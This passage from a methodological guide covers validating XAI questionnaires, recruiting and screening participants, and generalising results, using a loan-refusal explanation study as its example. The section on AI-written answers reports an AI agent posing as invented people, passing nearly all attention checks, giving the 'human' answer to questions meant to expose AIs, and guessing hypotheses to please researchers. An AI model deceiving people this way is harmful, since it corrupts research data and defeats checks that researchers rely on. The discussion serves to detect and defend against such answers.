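The case for some of the remaining items is less clear. The item on whether explanations helped the user understand causality, the scale's central idea, has a reported content validity ratio of .55. That value is impossible with 15 experts, because 12 "essential" votes give .60, which passes, and 11 give .47, which fails. The content validity indices of the nine remaining items average .69, and only two reach the usual minimum of .78. Attanasio and Mortezapour used a minimum of .60, and their index seems to cover simplicity and transparency as well as relevance.

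They advise caution because they did not test reliability. Researchers also cannot directly compare Italian scores with scores from the full scale. Suppose someone answers 4 to the nine shared items and 2 to the dropped one. The full scale gives 38 / 50 = .76 and the Italian version gives 36 / 45 = .80. A fair comparison would use only the nine shared items in both languages. Scores on both versions start at .20, not 0, and neutral answers throughout give .60.

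### Vilone and Longo's questionnaire and TechTra

Vilone and Longo piloted a first version of their questionnaire and then refined it. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (2023) describes an exploratory factor analysis, tests of Cronbach's alpha and a comparison of people's answers with quantitative metrics. Vilone and Longo call the questionnaire promising, valid and reliable.

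Comparing a questionnaire with computed metrics gives questionable evidence of whether it measures perceived quality. Liedeker and colleagues found that most such metrics had little relation to people's ratings of counterfactual explanations. A questionnaire could therefore measure perceptions well and still disagree with the metrics. Agreement would be more informative if the researchers had predicted which metrics people should notice, such as an explanation's length.

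Of the group, Hein and colleagues provide the best outside evidence. They began with 21 items, which 191 people used to rate a washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. They kept ten, covering topics such as how the product works, what personal data it uses and what it will do next. The personal-data item had one of the weakest loadings, but they kept it because earlier research found that users care about the subject.

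In a later experiment, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot that estimated their age and identified a flower. A hidden person controlled the robot. The robot explained to about half of the participants how it had reached its answers. This group's TechTra-P scores averaged 4.69 out of 7, compared with 3.96 for the others, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations (p = .018). TechTra-N scores did not differ significantly, as the researchers had expected.

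TechTra-P correlated .59 with the explainability part of an existing robot questionnaire and .61 with its predictability part. Its correlations with positive mood (.13) and with how stimulating the robot seemed (.10) were not significant. One would expect this pattern if the scale measured perceived transparency rather than a general liking for the robot, though attitudes towards robots also affected the scores.

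Hein and colleagues used principal components analysis and did not test a factor model. They compared an explanation only with no explanation, so a placebic explanation might have raised the scores just as much. They warn that a high score does not mean a product is better or that people understand it, since some users want less information than others.

### How items change as researchers reuse them

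Small changes of wording can alter what a high score means. These items from three of the questionnaires are about accuracy and trust:

| Questionnaire | Accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | The explanation "shows me how accurate" the tool is. | It "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. |
| XEQ | The information "showed me that the AI system performs well". | The experience "helped me build trust in the AI system". |
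| TechTra-P | It seems transparent "how accurately the technological product works". | It seems transparent "how much I can trust the technological product". |

Suppose an explanation reveals that the bank's model is wrong for a third of applicants. Someone could strongly agree with the accuracy and trust items in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, because the explanation has shown them when to be careful, but they should disagree with both XEQ items. A developer trying to raise XEQ scores would therefore have a reason to hide the model's mistakes.

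The accuracy item in XEQ apparently changed in two steps. The experts rated a version about how accurate the system is, and the researchers reworded it afterwards. They revised seven of the 18 items then, so the published relevance ratings for those seven apply to earlier wordings.

Something similar happened in the Italian translation. Item 3 originally meant "I could change the level of detail on request". After the experts' review it became "I was able to adjust the level of detail according to the requests received". In the new wording, the user seems to be responding to someone else's requests. Attanasio and Mortezapour do not describe a second back-translation, which could have caught the change in meaning.

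Studies also change the response format. The study of AI diagnosis used a scale from 1 to 21 and analysed each satisfaction item separately, so its averages and reliability cannot be compared directly with those from the five-point scale.

The article cited for a questionnaire can also lack the evidence attributed to it. Wijekoon and colleagues describe the Explanation Satisfaction Scale as an eight-item questionnaire with tests of content, construct and discriminant validity, citing the 2023 article. That article lists seven items and contains none of those tests.

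Researchers can use the same items but say they measure different constructs. For example, they have described the System Causability Scale as a measure of how usable an explanation interface is, of users' causal understanding, of satisfaction with the explanation process, and of how well people understand the model. Its ten items are unlikely to measure all four.

### Adopting, adapting or building

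Adopting a questionnaire unchanged makes sense if it measures the construct under study, participants can answer every item, and others have tested it on similar people and explanations. If only a few items don't fit, adapting those may be enough. Building a new questionnaire is justified when no published one covers the construct or most of the items would need rewriting.

None of these questionnaires fits the loan study well. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale includes an item on whether the explanation tells people how to use the system, but applicants don't use the bank's model. XEQ is for interactions, and the System Causability Scale mentions medical guidelines. TechTra-P has an item on what the product is doing at the moment, which makes little sense for a letter. None has separate, well-tested scores for clarity and usefulness, so the team was right to write its own items.

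The team could still borrow four items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on whether the explanation is satisfying, is detailed enough, seems complete and is useful for the reader's goals. These would need to be reworded to refer to the refusal instead of how the software works. The team should report them as adapted items, not as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and should not quote the original alpha. If the full scale's alpha is .86, four items of the same quality would have an alpha of only about .75.

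How much retesting an adaptation needs depends on the change:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Filling in the system's name where the scale leaves a blank | Understanding, in a few interviews |
| Rewording an item | Relevance to the construct, understanding in interviews, and correlations with the other items |
| Dropping items | Coverage of the construct, reliability and factor structure |
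| Changing the response options | Understanding of the labels, the spread of answers and reliability |
| Translating the scale | Back-translation of the final wording, interviews, reliability and factor structure |
| Using it with new kinds of people or explanations | Understanding, reliability, factor structure and known-groups validity |
| Combining items from several scales | Everything, as for a new scale |

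Comparing averages across languages or groups also requires measurement invariance, which means the items relate to the construct in the same way in each group. A similar alpha in both languages does not establish this, because a badly translated item can lower everyone's ratings on that item without weakening its correlations with the other items.

A team that changes the wording or response format can test the effect by randomly assigning people to the old or new version and showing everyone the same explanations. Comparing how well each version separates a good explanation from a bad one is more useful than comparing alphas, since a reworded scale can become more consistent while measuring something else. For the borrowed loan items, the team could include an explanation that honestly describes the model's weaknesses and check that doing so doesn't lower its score on either version.

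## Recruiting participants and screening their answers

Researchers who propose a new way of explaining AI often don't test it on anyone. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and judged that 128 had tested a method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

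The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers, so they counted any study that described its participants in other words as untested. Their search covered "user" followed by words such as "test", "feedback" or "interview", but not the common phrase "user study". Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, so 128 seems low for the whole field. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which involved users. But they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%.

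Researchers who do involve people often report little about them. Of the 128 papers, 13 gave no number of participants and three gave only an approximate one. Many left out the participants' education, expertise or relationship to the authors, so readers can't tell whether the participants had a reason to rate generously. Healthcare studies have similar gaps. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues rejected 19 papers for missing details and another 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge. For example, people with no medical background judged predictions of breast cancer. The 82 studies they kept had 34.5 participants on average and did not report how much most groups of participants knew about AI.

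### Students and people trained in AI

Students are cheap to recruit, but they tend to be young, educated and used to tests. Computer science students also know far more about AI than most people who will receive an explanation.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 Mechanical Turk workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education. They watched videos of three robots making identical moves to fetch supplies. One robot gave reasons in words, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the unlabelled numbers behind its choices. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable their explanations were.

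The robot that gave reasons tended to rank first in both groups. But the AI students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were 2.15 times those of the other group. The AI students also considered the numerical robot more intelligent than the one that announced its moves (p = .011), while the other group had no clear preference. The unlabelled numbers should have explained very little to anyone, so the students seem to have favoured them because the format was familiar. In the loan study, AI students might favour explanation B, which has a bar for every factor, more than loan applicants would.

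The two groups also came from different sources, a single university course and an online marketplace, so AI training may not account for the whole difference. A third group of students from other subjects would have helped to separate the effect of training from that of recruitment source.

Knowledge of AI seems to matter less among ordinary panel members. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people from Prolific reviewed comments that an AI system had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, along with explanations of the labels. Their experience with AI correlated only .09 with how well they felt they understood the system. But nearly everyone rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If a sample that included AI developers had two and a half times that spread, the same relationship would produce a correlation of about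 .21. The study therefore doesn't show that AI students would rate explanations as laypeople do.

Knowledge of the subject can matter too. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) showed the same explanations of a medical algorithm to 94 people from Prolific and 69 medical students. These are the average ratings of how well they understood two of the charts:

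| | Prolific members | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| First chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Second chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |

The panel members slightly favoured the first chart and the students favoured the second. The standard deviations were all above 2, and the separate analyses of each format found no reliable difference between the charts. Still, a team that recruited only one group could have picked a different chart depending on which group it recruited.

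Adding a few experts to a study rarely shows whether experts and crowdworkers rate explanations differently. *Explainable agency* (2024) gave five items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to Mechanical Turk workers and five industry experts with a defence background. With only five experts, the difference between the groups must be about 1.3 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even with hundreds of crowdworkers.

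Students can also be so enthusiastic that their ratings leave almost no room for a better explanation to score higher. In *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency* (2026), 24 of 30 respondents, most of them medical students, gave the top rating to a statement that explanations help them understand.

To check for these effects, the loan team could ask participants a few factual questions about AI and about credit, then see whether the difference in ratings between explanations A and B depends on their answers. If every student in the sample knows a lot about AI, the team will need a second group that knows less.

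### Colleagues and employees

People who work for the organisation that built an explanation know its vocabulary and often its purpose. They may rate it generously out of goodwill towards the team or fear of criticising their employer's product. Both are demand effects, in which people adjust their answers to what they think the researchers want. Universities face the same risk. For example, the eight volunteers who rated explanations for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale came from its first author's institute.

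Knowing who or what wrote an answer can change how professionals rate it. In an experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), doctors rated medical answers written by other doctors or by AI. Three of them knew the source of each answer and six did not. Those who knew rated the AI's answers significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. With so few doctors, some of the gap could reflect who happened to be in each group. But if doctors give lower ratings to a competitor, employees might well be too generous when rating their own company's work.

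The bank could test for this by telling a random half of its staff that an outside supplier wrote the letter. If that half gives lower ratings than the other, loyalty or fear was raising the ratings. The bank could also ask staff to rate the empty letter from the known-groups test, since those who are being kind will probably rate that too highly. Someone outside the bank should collect the answers, and managers should see only averages.

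Random assignment helps only partly. If staff are equally generous to explanations A and B, the difference between their ratings is unaffected, unless the ratings cluster at the top of the scale. But if staff know that A is the new version their colleagues have spent a year on, the difference is biased.

Strangers can also guess what researchers want. Suh and colleagues describe studies that compared a new method with a baseline containing grammatical errors or logical flaws, which makes it obvious which answer the researchers prefer. Showing each person only one explanation hides the comparison. Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was trying to show, and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different ratings.

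### Mailing lists and online communities

An invitation to a mailing list or forum reaches people who already care about its topic, and the most interested are the most likely to reply. Suppose a consumer-finance forum has 400 enthusiasts, who would give explanation A an average rating of 4.2, and 600 other members, who would give it 3.4. The average for the whole forum would be 3.72. If 20% of the enthusiasts reply but only 5% of the others do, the survey gets 80 enthusiasts and 30 others, and their average rating is 3.98.

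The team would see only the 3.98. To check for this problem, it can ask people how interested they are in the topic and compare early replies with those that came after a reminder, since people who needed a reminder may be more like those who never replied. The team should also report how many people received the invitation, if it knows.

Paying people through an open link also gives those who don't meet the criteria an incentive to take part, a problem that Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, described to Retraction Watch in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that one researcher found social networks where people share ways of getting into paid surveys. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little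 or no English.

### Paid panels

Panels such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk offer a wider range of ages and occupations than a university class, but their members can be very experienced at taking studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. These people had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each in just over three years. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific members, about 63% said they used ChatGPT every week. That survey had no minimum experience requirement, but people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented.

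Experienced panel members have seen many rating scales and attention checks, and may be quicker to guess what a study is about. Researchers often select for experience. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) accepted only Mechanical Turk workers with more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 97%. Of the 160 workers whose work it kept, 148 reported at least a bachelor's degree, a much higher share than among American adults. The loan team could ask the panel how many studies each person has completed recently and test whether the ratings depend on that number.

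A study may also need people whom a bank has refused, and false claims do the most damage when recruiting this group. Suppose 5% of panel members have had a refusal in the past year, and 3% of the rest would claim one to get into a paid study. Of every 1,000 people asked, 50 would truthfully report a refusal and about 29 would falsely claim one, so more than a third of those who appeared to qualify would not. It is safer to use information that members gave when they joined the panel, or to ask about several financial events without revealing which one qualifies.

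The choice of panel affects both data quality and cost. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Platforms with their own members gave better human data than hybrids, which did better than marketplaces that pass people on from other suppliers. Platforms with their own members also cost the least per usable answer. Prolific, which runs such a platform, funded the study and employs Gordon, so independent confirmation would be useful.

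### When a convenience sample is the right choice

A few colleagues or students can often find major faults before a study begins. If 20% of readers would misunderstand an item, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten testers will misunderstand it. This works only if the testers have the same difficulties as everyone else. If a piece of banking jargon confuses 20% of applicants but only 2% of bank staff, ten staff members have an 18% chance of revealing the problem.

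Sometimes students or staff are the intended users. If a bank's call-centre workers have to explain refusals over the phone, the bank should ask them about the explanations, while guarding against answers influenced by loyalty or fear. Most of the healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed involved people with medical training, which was sensible because most of the tools were for clinicians. Only eight included people with personal experience of the condition, such as patients.

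### Screening for careless answers

An attention check asks for a specific response, for example "Choose 'disagree' for this statement". A single check makes many mistakes. Suppose an attentive person misses 10% of checks, and someone clicking at random passes 20% of them because there are five options. These are the results of three possible rules:

| Rule for excluding people | Attentive people excluded | Random clickers kept |
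|---|---|---|
| Fails the only check | 10% | 20% |
| Fails both of two checks | 1% | 36% |
| Fails at least four of ten checks | 1.3% | Under 0.1% |

*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* used the last rule, which removed 113 of 273 submissions, although the workers had excellent approval records. Ten checks would be too many for an eight-item questionnaire. The loan team could use two and combine them with other signs of carelessness.

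Speed is one such sign. Nimmo and colleagues looked for people who reviewed a comment in one to three seconds or paused for more than five minutes. Most people take over 30 seconds to read a 150-word letter, so someone who finishes in five seconds has not read it. Any cutoff should be low enough to catch only impossible times, because fast readers and people who know about loans will need less time. The paragraph and the chart also need separate cutoffs.

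Another sign is straight-lining, or giving the same answer to every item. It is weak evidence when all the items are positive, since a person who found the letter fairly clear and useful could honestly choose 4 for all eight. It is stronger evidence when some items are reversed.

Careless answers usually make real differences look smaller. If 10% of each group answer at random, a true gap of 0.40 points shrinks to 0.36. Excluding people who fail a check can shrink the gap even more if the explanation affects who fails. Suppose clarity averages 3.9 for explanation A and 3.5 for explanation B. Only 5% of A's readers fail the check, compared with 20% of B's, who give up on its crowded chart and click through. If those who fail give an average rating of 2.8 in both groups, excluding them raises A to 3.96 and B to 3.68. The gap falls from 0.40 to 0.28 because the team has removed the people who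 gave up on B's chart.

Attention checks are safest before people see an explanation, because the explanation can't yet have affected them. The team should set its exclusion rules before it collects data, report how many people it excluded from each group, and show the results with and without them. Difficult checks also remove people with less education and non-native speakers. The bank particularly needs to hear from these people, since they may have the most trouble with its letters.

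### Answers written by AI

Attention checks were designed to catch careless people and simple bots. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) describes an AI agent that could take surveys by itself. For each survey, the agent received an invented person's age, education, income and other details, and it kept its earlier answers in memory. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type one thing and AIs to type another, it always gave the human answer. Completing a survey this way cost about five cents, while a survey typically pays $1.50.

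The agent also gave coherent answers to rating scales, including reversed items. Its answers to the questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking had an alpha of .99. A high alpha is therefore no evidence that a human filled in the questionnaire.

Westwood's most worrying result for experimenters is a demand effect. In a replication of a study on support for military strikes, the agent usually guessed the hypothesis. It was 34 percentage points more willing to strike a non-democracy than a democracy, compared with about 9 points for people in an earlier replication. Answers like these can create a difference, unlike careless answers, which shrink one. If 5% of the loan participants were agents that rated A two points higher than B to please the researchers, they would add 0.1 points to the gap between A and B.

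Westwood showed that an agent can do this, but did not show that agents are common on panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who ask a chatbot for help. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound and explains much of the variation in the estimates.

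Two studies looked for AI help in written answers by checking for pasted text and too few keystrokes. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, analysed three studies with 928 people on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues instead compared people's ChatGPT histories with when they were completing studies.

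| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% on Prolific |
| Asher and colleagues | People who pasted or outsourced written answers | About 9% on Prolific |
| Xu and Malkin | People with at least one AI-assisted written answer | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
| Gordon and colleagues | Autonomous agents | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |

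The 1% and 9% figures are compatible. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies of every kind, while Asher and colleagues examined studies with written questions, where people are more tempted to use AI. Sehgal and colleagues could also see only ChatGPT use, and most of the 408 people used other AI services too. But their study included only regular ChatGPT users, which may have raised its figure.

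The number of autonomous agents is less certain. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some people may have failed online because they were less attentive at home than they would be in a laboratory. Retraction Watch reports that the checker Gordon and colleagues used correctly classified 125 surveys by AI agents and 124 by humans. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't examine the checker. The flagged responses in that study were of poor quality, which suggests they came from old-fashioned bots rather than modern AI.

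The immediate risk looks small for a study that only collects ratings on Prolific. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved ratings, choices or exact answers. At that rate, the loan team should expect about one such submission among its 200. The risk to the team's other measures is greater, because the people whom Asher and colleagues flagged did up to 1.5 standard deviations better on tasks than everyone else. In a test of understanding, a few of them could make a letter look much more helpful than it is.

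Panels have responded with new checks. Prolific released one for AI-written text in May 2025, and its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says it added one for autonomous agents in February 2026. In *Introducing authenticity checks*, Haycraft Mee (2026) reports Prolific's own figures of 100% accuracy for agents in testing and 98.7% precision for text, meaning that AI wrote 98.7% of the answers the check flagged. Precision depends on how common AI answers are. If AI wrote half of the answers in Prolific's test, then in a study where it wrote only 1%, about 43% of the flagged answers would be AI-written.

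Neither check is designed to catch a person who asks a chatbot which rating to choose and then clicks on it. Panels also do little to punish AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had received a payment decision in studies that explicitly banned AI. The researchers running those studies had approved and paid for all 60. Of the 408 people, 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so panels could prevent most such submissions by tracking members across studies.

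Researchers can't easily tell from the answers alone whether participants used AI. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors could recognise fully generated text but did little better than chance when an agent had completed the whole survey. Participants' behaviour is more revealing, so the loan team should record pasting and keystrokes for any written comments, and should also ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific members they asked not to use it, although the comparison group was also small. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell but the answers got worse.

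## Deciding how far the results generalise

Even if all 200 participants are real people who read the letter carefully, they are panel members, not applicants whom the bank has turned down. How much this matters depends on what the loan team wants to claim. The claim might be about an average ("explanation A scored 3.9 out of 5 for clarity"), a difference ("explanation A was clearer than explanation B") or the questionnaire itself ("these four items measure perceived clarity reliably"). Each could be true of panel members but false of applicants, for different reasons.

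Average ratings are the least likely to generalise, because they rise whenever a sample contains more people who rate generously. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), most participants used XAI tools at least weekly, and those who used them more often gave higher ratings of their own understanding (*r* = .38) and of trust (*r* = .27). Loan applicants probably use such tools much less. If their use were one standard deviation lower, the same relationship would put their average rating of understanding .38 standard deviations lower.

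### When the difference itself changes

Random assignment gives the team a fair estimate of A's average advantage among its participants, and the estimate also holds for applicants if the effect is the same for everyone. But suppose people who know machine learning rate A 0.8 points higher than B, because they can fill in what a short paragraph leaves out, while everyone else rates it 0.1 points lower:

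| | Share who know machine learning | Average advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 90% | .9 × .8 + .1 × (−.1) = +.71 |
| Applicants | 10% | .1 × .8 + .9 × (−.1) = −.01 |

Even a flawless experiment could lead the bank to expect a large benefit that its applicants would not get. The team would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting that experts and non-experts react differently, because only 20 of the 200 participants would be non-experts. With ten non-experts for each letter, the margin of error for the difference between their ratings of the two letters would be almost 0.9 points either way.

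XAI researchers have some evidence that effects vary like this. In the robot experiment by Ehsan and colleagues, AI students ranked the robot that gave reasons above the one that only announced its moves on all five qualities. People without an AI background significantly preferred it on only one, friendliness. This difference is only suggestive, because the second group was slightly smaller and its preferences may have been just as strong without reaching significance. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) gives a reason to expect variation. Non-specialists treated explanations as their only way to understand the model's output, and mostly an insufficient one, while experts used them to check the model against their own knowledge. An explanation that helps experts check a model may therefore be poor for non-specialists trying to learn from it.

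Nimmo and colleagues' study of toxic comments looks more reassuring. Of the characteristics they examined, including gender, personality and experience with AI, only age and openness to experience were related to how well people actually understood the system. They use this result to question the value of tailoring explanations to individuals. But all the participants saw explanations in the same format, so the study can't show whether different people would do better with different formats.

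### How wrong a non-random average can be

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the gap between a sample's average and the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings that everyone in the population would give. The selection correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the population between a person's rating and whether that person is in the sample (1 if so, 0 if not). The formula holds for any method of recruitment, provided the recorded answers are accurate.

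Suppose the bank has a million potential applicants, the sample has 200 people, and ρ is .005. Then f is .0002, the square root is 70.7, and the error is .005 × 70.7 = .35 standard deviations. A random sample of eight people would typically be off by about the same amount, because its standard error is 1 / √8 = .35.

A correlation of .005 can reflect strong selection, because nearly everyone in the population is outside the sample. If half of the applicants liked the letter and were about twice as likely to take part as the half who did not, the correlation would be .005. That could easily happen on a panel whose members are used to reading instructions.

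Recruiting 2,000 people in the same way would still give an average .35 standard deviations too high, because those who liked the letter would still be twice as likely to take part. The correlation ρ would rise to .016, while the confidence interval would shrink from .14 standard deviations either way to .04. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The usual 95% interval would contain the true average in about one in a thousand studies of 200 people, but in about 65% of studies of 20 people, because the interval would be wider.

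Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large online survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as informative as a random sample of 400.

The loan team can't calculate ρ from its data, because everyone in the data took part, but it can work out how large ρ would have to be for a claim to be wrong. If the standard deviation is 1.0, a population that is neutral on average (3.0) could produce a sample average of 3.9 only if ρ were about .013. The team can then consider whether its recruitment could have been that selective.

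The same formula gives the error in the difference between A and B if each person's rating is replaced by how much more they would favour A. If everyone favours A by the same amount, σ is zero, and even a very unrepresentative sample gives the right answer apart from chance. In the machine-learning example, σ is .27 and ρ is .0377, so the error is .0377 × 70.7 × .27 = .72 points, which is the gap between +.71 and −.01.

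*Big data, big problems* (2021) defends a large COVID-19 survey that critics had examined using Meng's framework. It accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination rates, but argues that the survey was meant to detect changes quickly, such as a sudden rise in symptoms. A bias that stays the same from week to week cancels out of a trend, just as raters' generosity cancels out when the same sample compares two letters. The paper also notes that the framework covers only sampling bias, not other sources of survey error. For the loan team, one such source is a questionnaire that works differently for different people.

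### Whether the questionnaire works the same way elsewhere

A factor model treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × opinion + error

The loading here is in rating points. The intercept is the answer that a person with a reference level of opinion, usually set at zero, would typically give. Measurement invariance means that these quantities are equal across groups, and researchers test it in steps:

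| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the scale has the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Correlations, and the gap between A and B |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

At each step, researchers check whether the stricter model fits noticeably worse. A common rule is that the comparative fit index (CFI) should not fall by more than .010.

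Suppose the bank translates the questionnaire for a second country, and the translation of "I could follow the explanation easily" is a stronger statement than the original. People with the same opinion answer 0.8 points lower on that item, which lowers the four-item clarity score by 0.2. The bank would wrongly conclude that its letters are less clear there. The comparison between A and B within that country would still be valid, because the translation lowers both scores equally.

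An item's intercept can also differ between the two explanations. The item "I understood what each factor in the explanation meant" covers two or three factors in explanation A but every factor in explanation B. Someone who found both equally clear overall might still give B a lower score on this item. Random assignment does not prevent this, so the team should check whether A's advantage remains without this item.

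Alpha can differ between groups even if the items work equally well in each. Students on one course, for example, might have more similar opinions than other people. If their opinion variance were 0.3 instead of the 0.8 in the earlier clarity example, and error variance stayed at 0.2, reliability would fall from .80 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = .60. A high alpha among students may also not hold for people who misread more of the items. The factor structure can change too. People who find the language difficult may answer every item from a general impression, which would merge clarity and usefulness into one factor.

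*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a 22-item trust questionnaire on 1,426 people from a Chinese panel and from Prolific in the United States. The items formed the same four factors in both countries and had similar loadings, but only some of the intercepts were equal, so the researchers let the others differ between countries. This accepted solution allows a fair comparison of the countries' averages in a model that makes the same adjustment, but ordinary average scores do not include that adjustment.

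In their conclusion, Sun and colleagues nevertheless call the scale invariant across cultures, without this qualification. They sorted people into six trust profiles and found that Americans were less likely than Chinese participants to be in the high-trust groups. If they sorted people using ordinary averages, as the published plots suggest, some of that difference could come from the items rather than from trust itself.

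Their data also show how unstable an average from a panel can be. Americans recruited through Prolific rated the importance of generative AI in their daily lives at 2.94 in an earlier survey for the same project and at 4.87 in the validation survey. The Chinese figures were 5.58 and 5.77, so the gap between the countries shrank from 2.64 points to 0.90. The validation survey excluded 35 people, some of them because they had never used generative AI, but that is too few to explain the change.

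Comparing more countries makes invariance harder to achieve. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) used a method that allows small differences between countries, but invariance still did not hold for ratings of scientists' integrity across 56 countries and regions.

### What XAI papers claim about people they did not test

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), the philosophers Uwe Peters and Mary Carman reviewed 220 XAI user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. They found that 68% made at least one claim about people or users in general, and 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 152 studies that presented their participants as laypeople, 70% contained no sign that the researchers had checked whether those people had a technical background.

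They found no significant evidence that papers with broader conclusions had larger samples (p = .061), but the link became significant when they excluded 14 papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = .027). By Meng's reasoning, a larger sample would be a poor justification for a broader claim anyway, unless recruitment was also less selective.

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, asked where the participants came from. This review covered 206 studies from the same literature search, so it is not independent of the earlier one. Almost half (99) did not name a country or region. Peters and Carman classified the other 107 by whether their participants came from WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic):

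| Participants' countries | Papers | Papers with unrestricted conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 (81%) | 63 |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 (8%) | 5 |
| Both | 11 (10%) | 7 |
| Total | 107 | 75 (70%) |

Two outsiders who classified a quarter of the papers agreed fairly well with Peters and Carman (kappa of .66 and .74). But the standard was strict, since a single sentence such as "users prefer X" made a paper unrestricted, even if it limited its claims elsewhere. Using the past tense was enough to make a sentence restricted. One of the suggested corrections only changes "users understand" to "users understood", which adds no information about who took part. The 70% is therefore the share of papers with broad wording, and nobody knows how many of their broad conclusions are false.

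Peters and Carman accept that some of the generalisations may be justified, but they object that the papers do not justify them, since 94% of the 206 gave no sign that the researchers were aware that culture might affect the results. They cite psychological research in which Western participants tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs and character, while participants in countries such as India, Korea and China more often mentioned social roles and circumstances. By analogy, some loan applicants might prefer "The bank's rules limit lending to people with your level of debt" to "The model gave most weight to your debt." This hypothesis is reasonable, but none of the 206 studies had tested it.

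*Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), a later review, found similar samples in studies of systems that recommend things such as films or products and explain why. The typical participant was an educated American in their twenties or thirties. Of the 121 explainability studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in 2025, only 34 reported what participants knew about AI, and 61 did not report participants' ages.

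Knowing someone's country also gives only a rough idea of how they will react. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries and found that only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries. So adding a second country to the loan study might matter less than adding people who find official letters hard to read.

### Quotas, weights and a second population

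Weighting corrects a sample's make-up after the fact. In the machine-learning example, experts are 90% of the sample and 10% of applicants, so each expert gets a weight of .1 / .9 = .11 and each non-expert a weight of .9 / .1 = 9. The weighted difference is −.01, which is correct. But 20 people now supply 90% of the answer, and the effective sample size falls to:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 200² / 1,622 = 25

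Even this figure measures only the precision lost to unequal weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that it does not account for any remaining selection bias.

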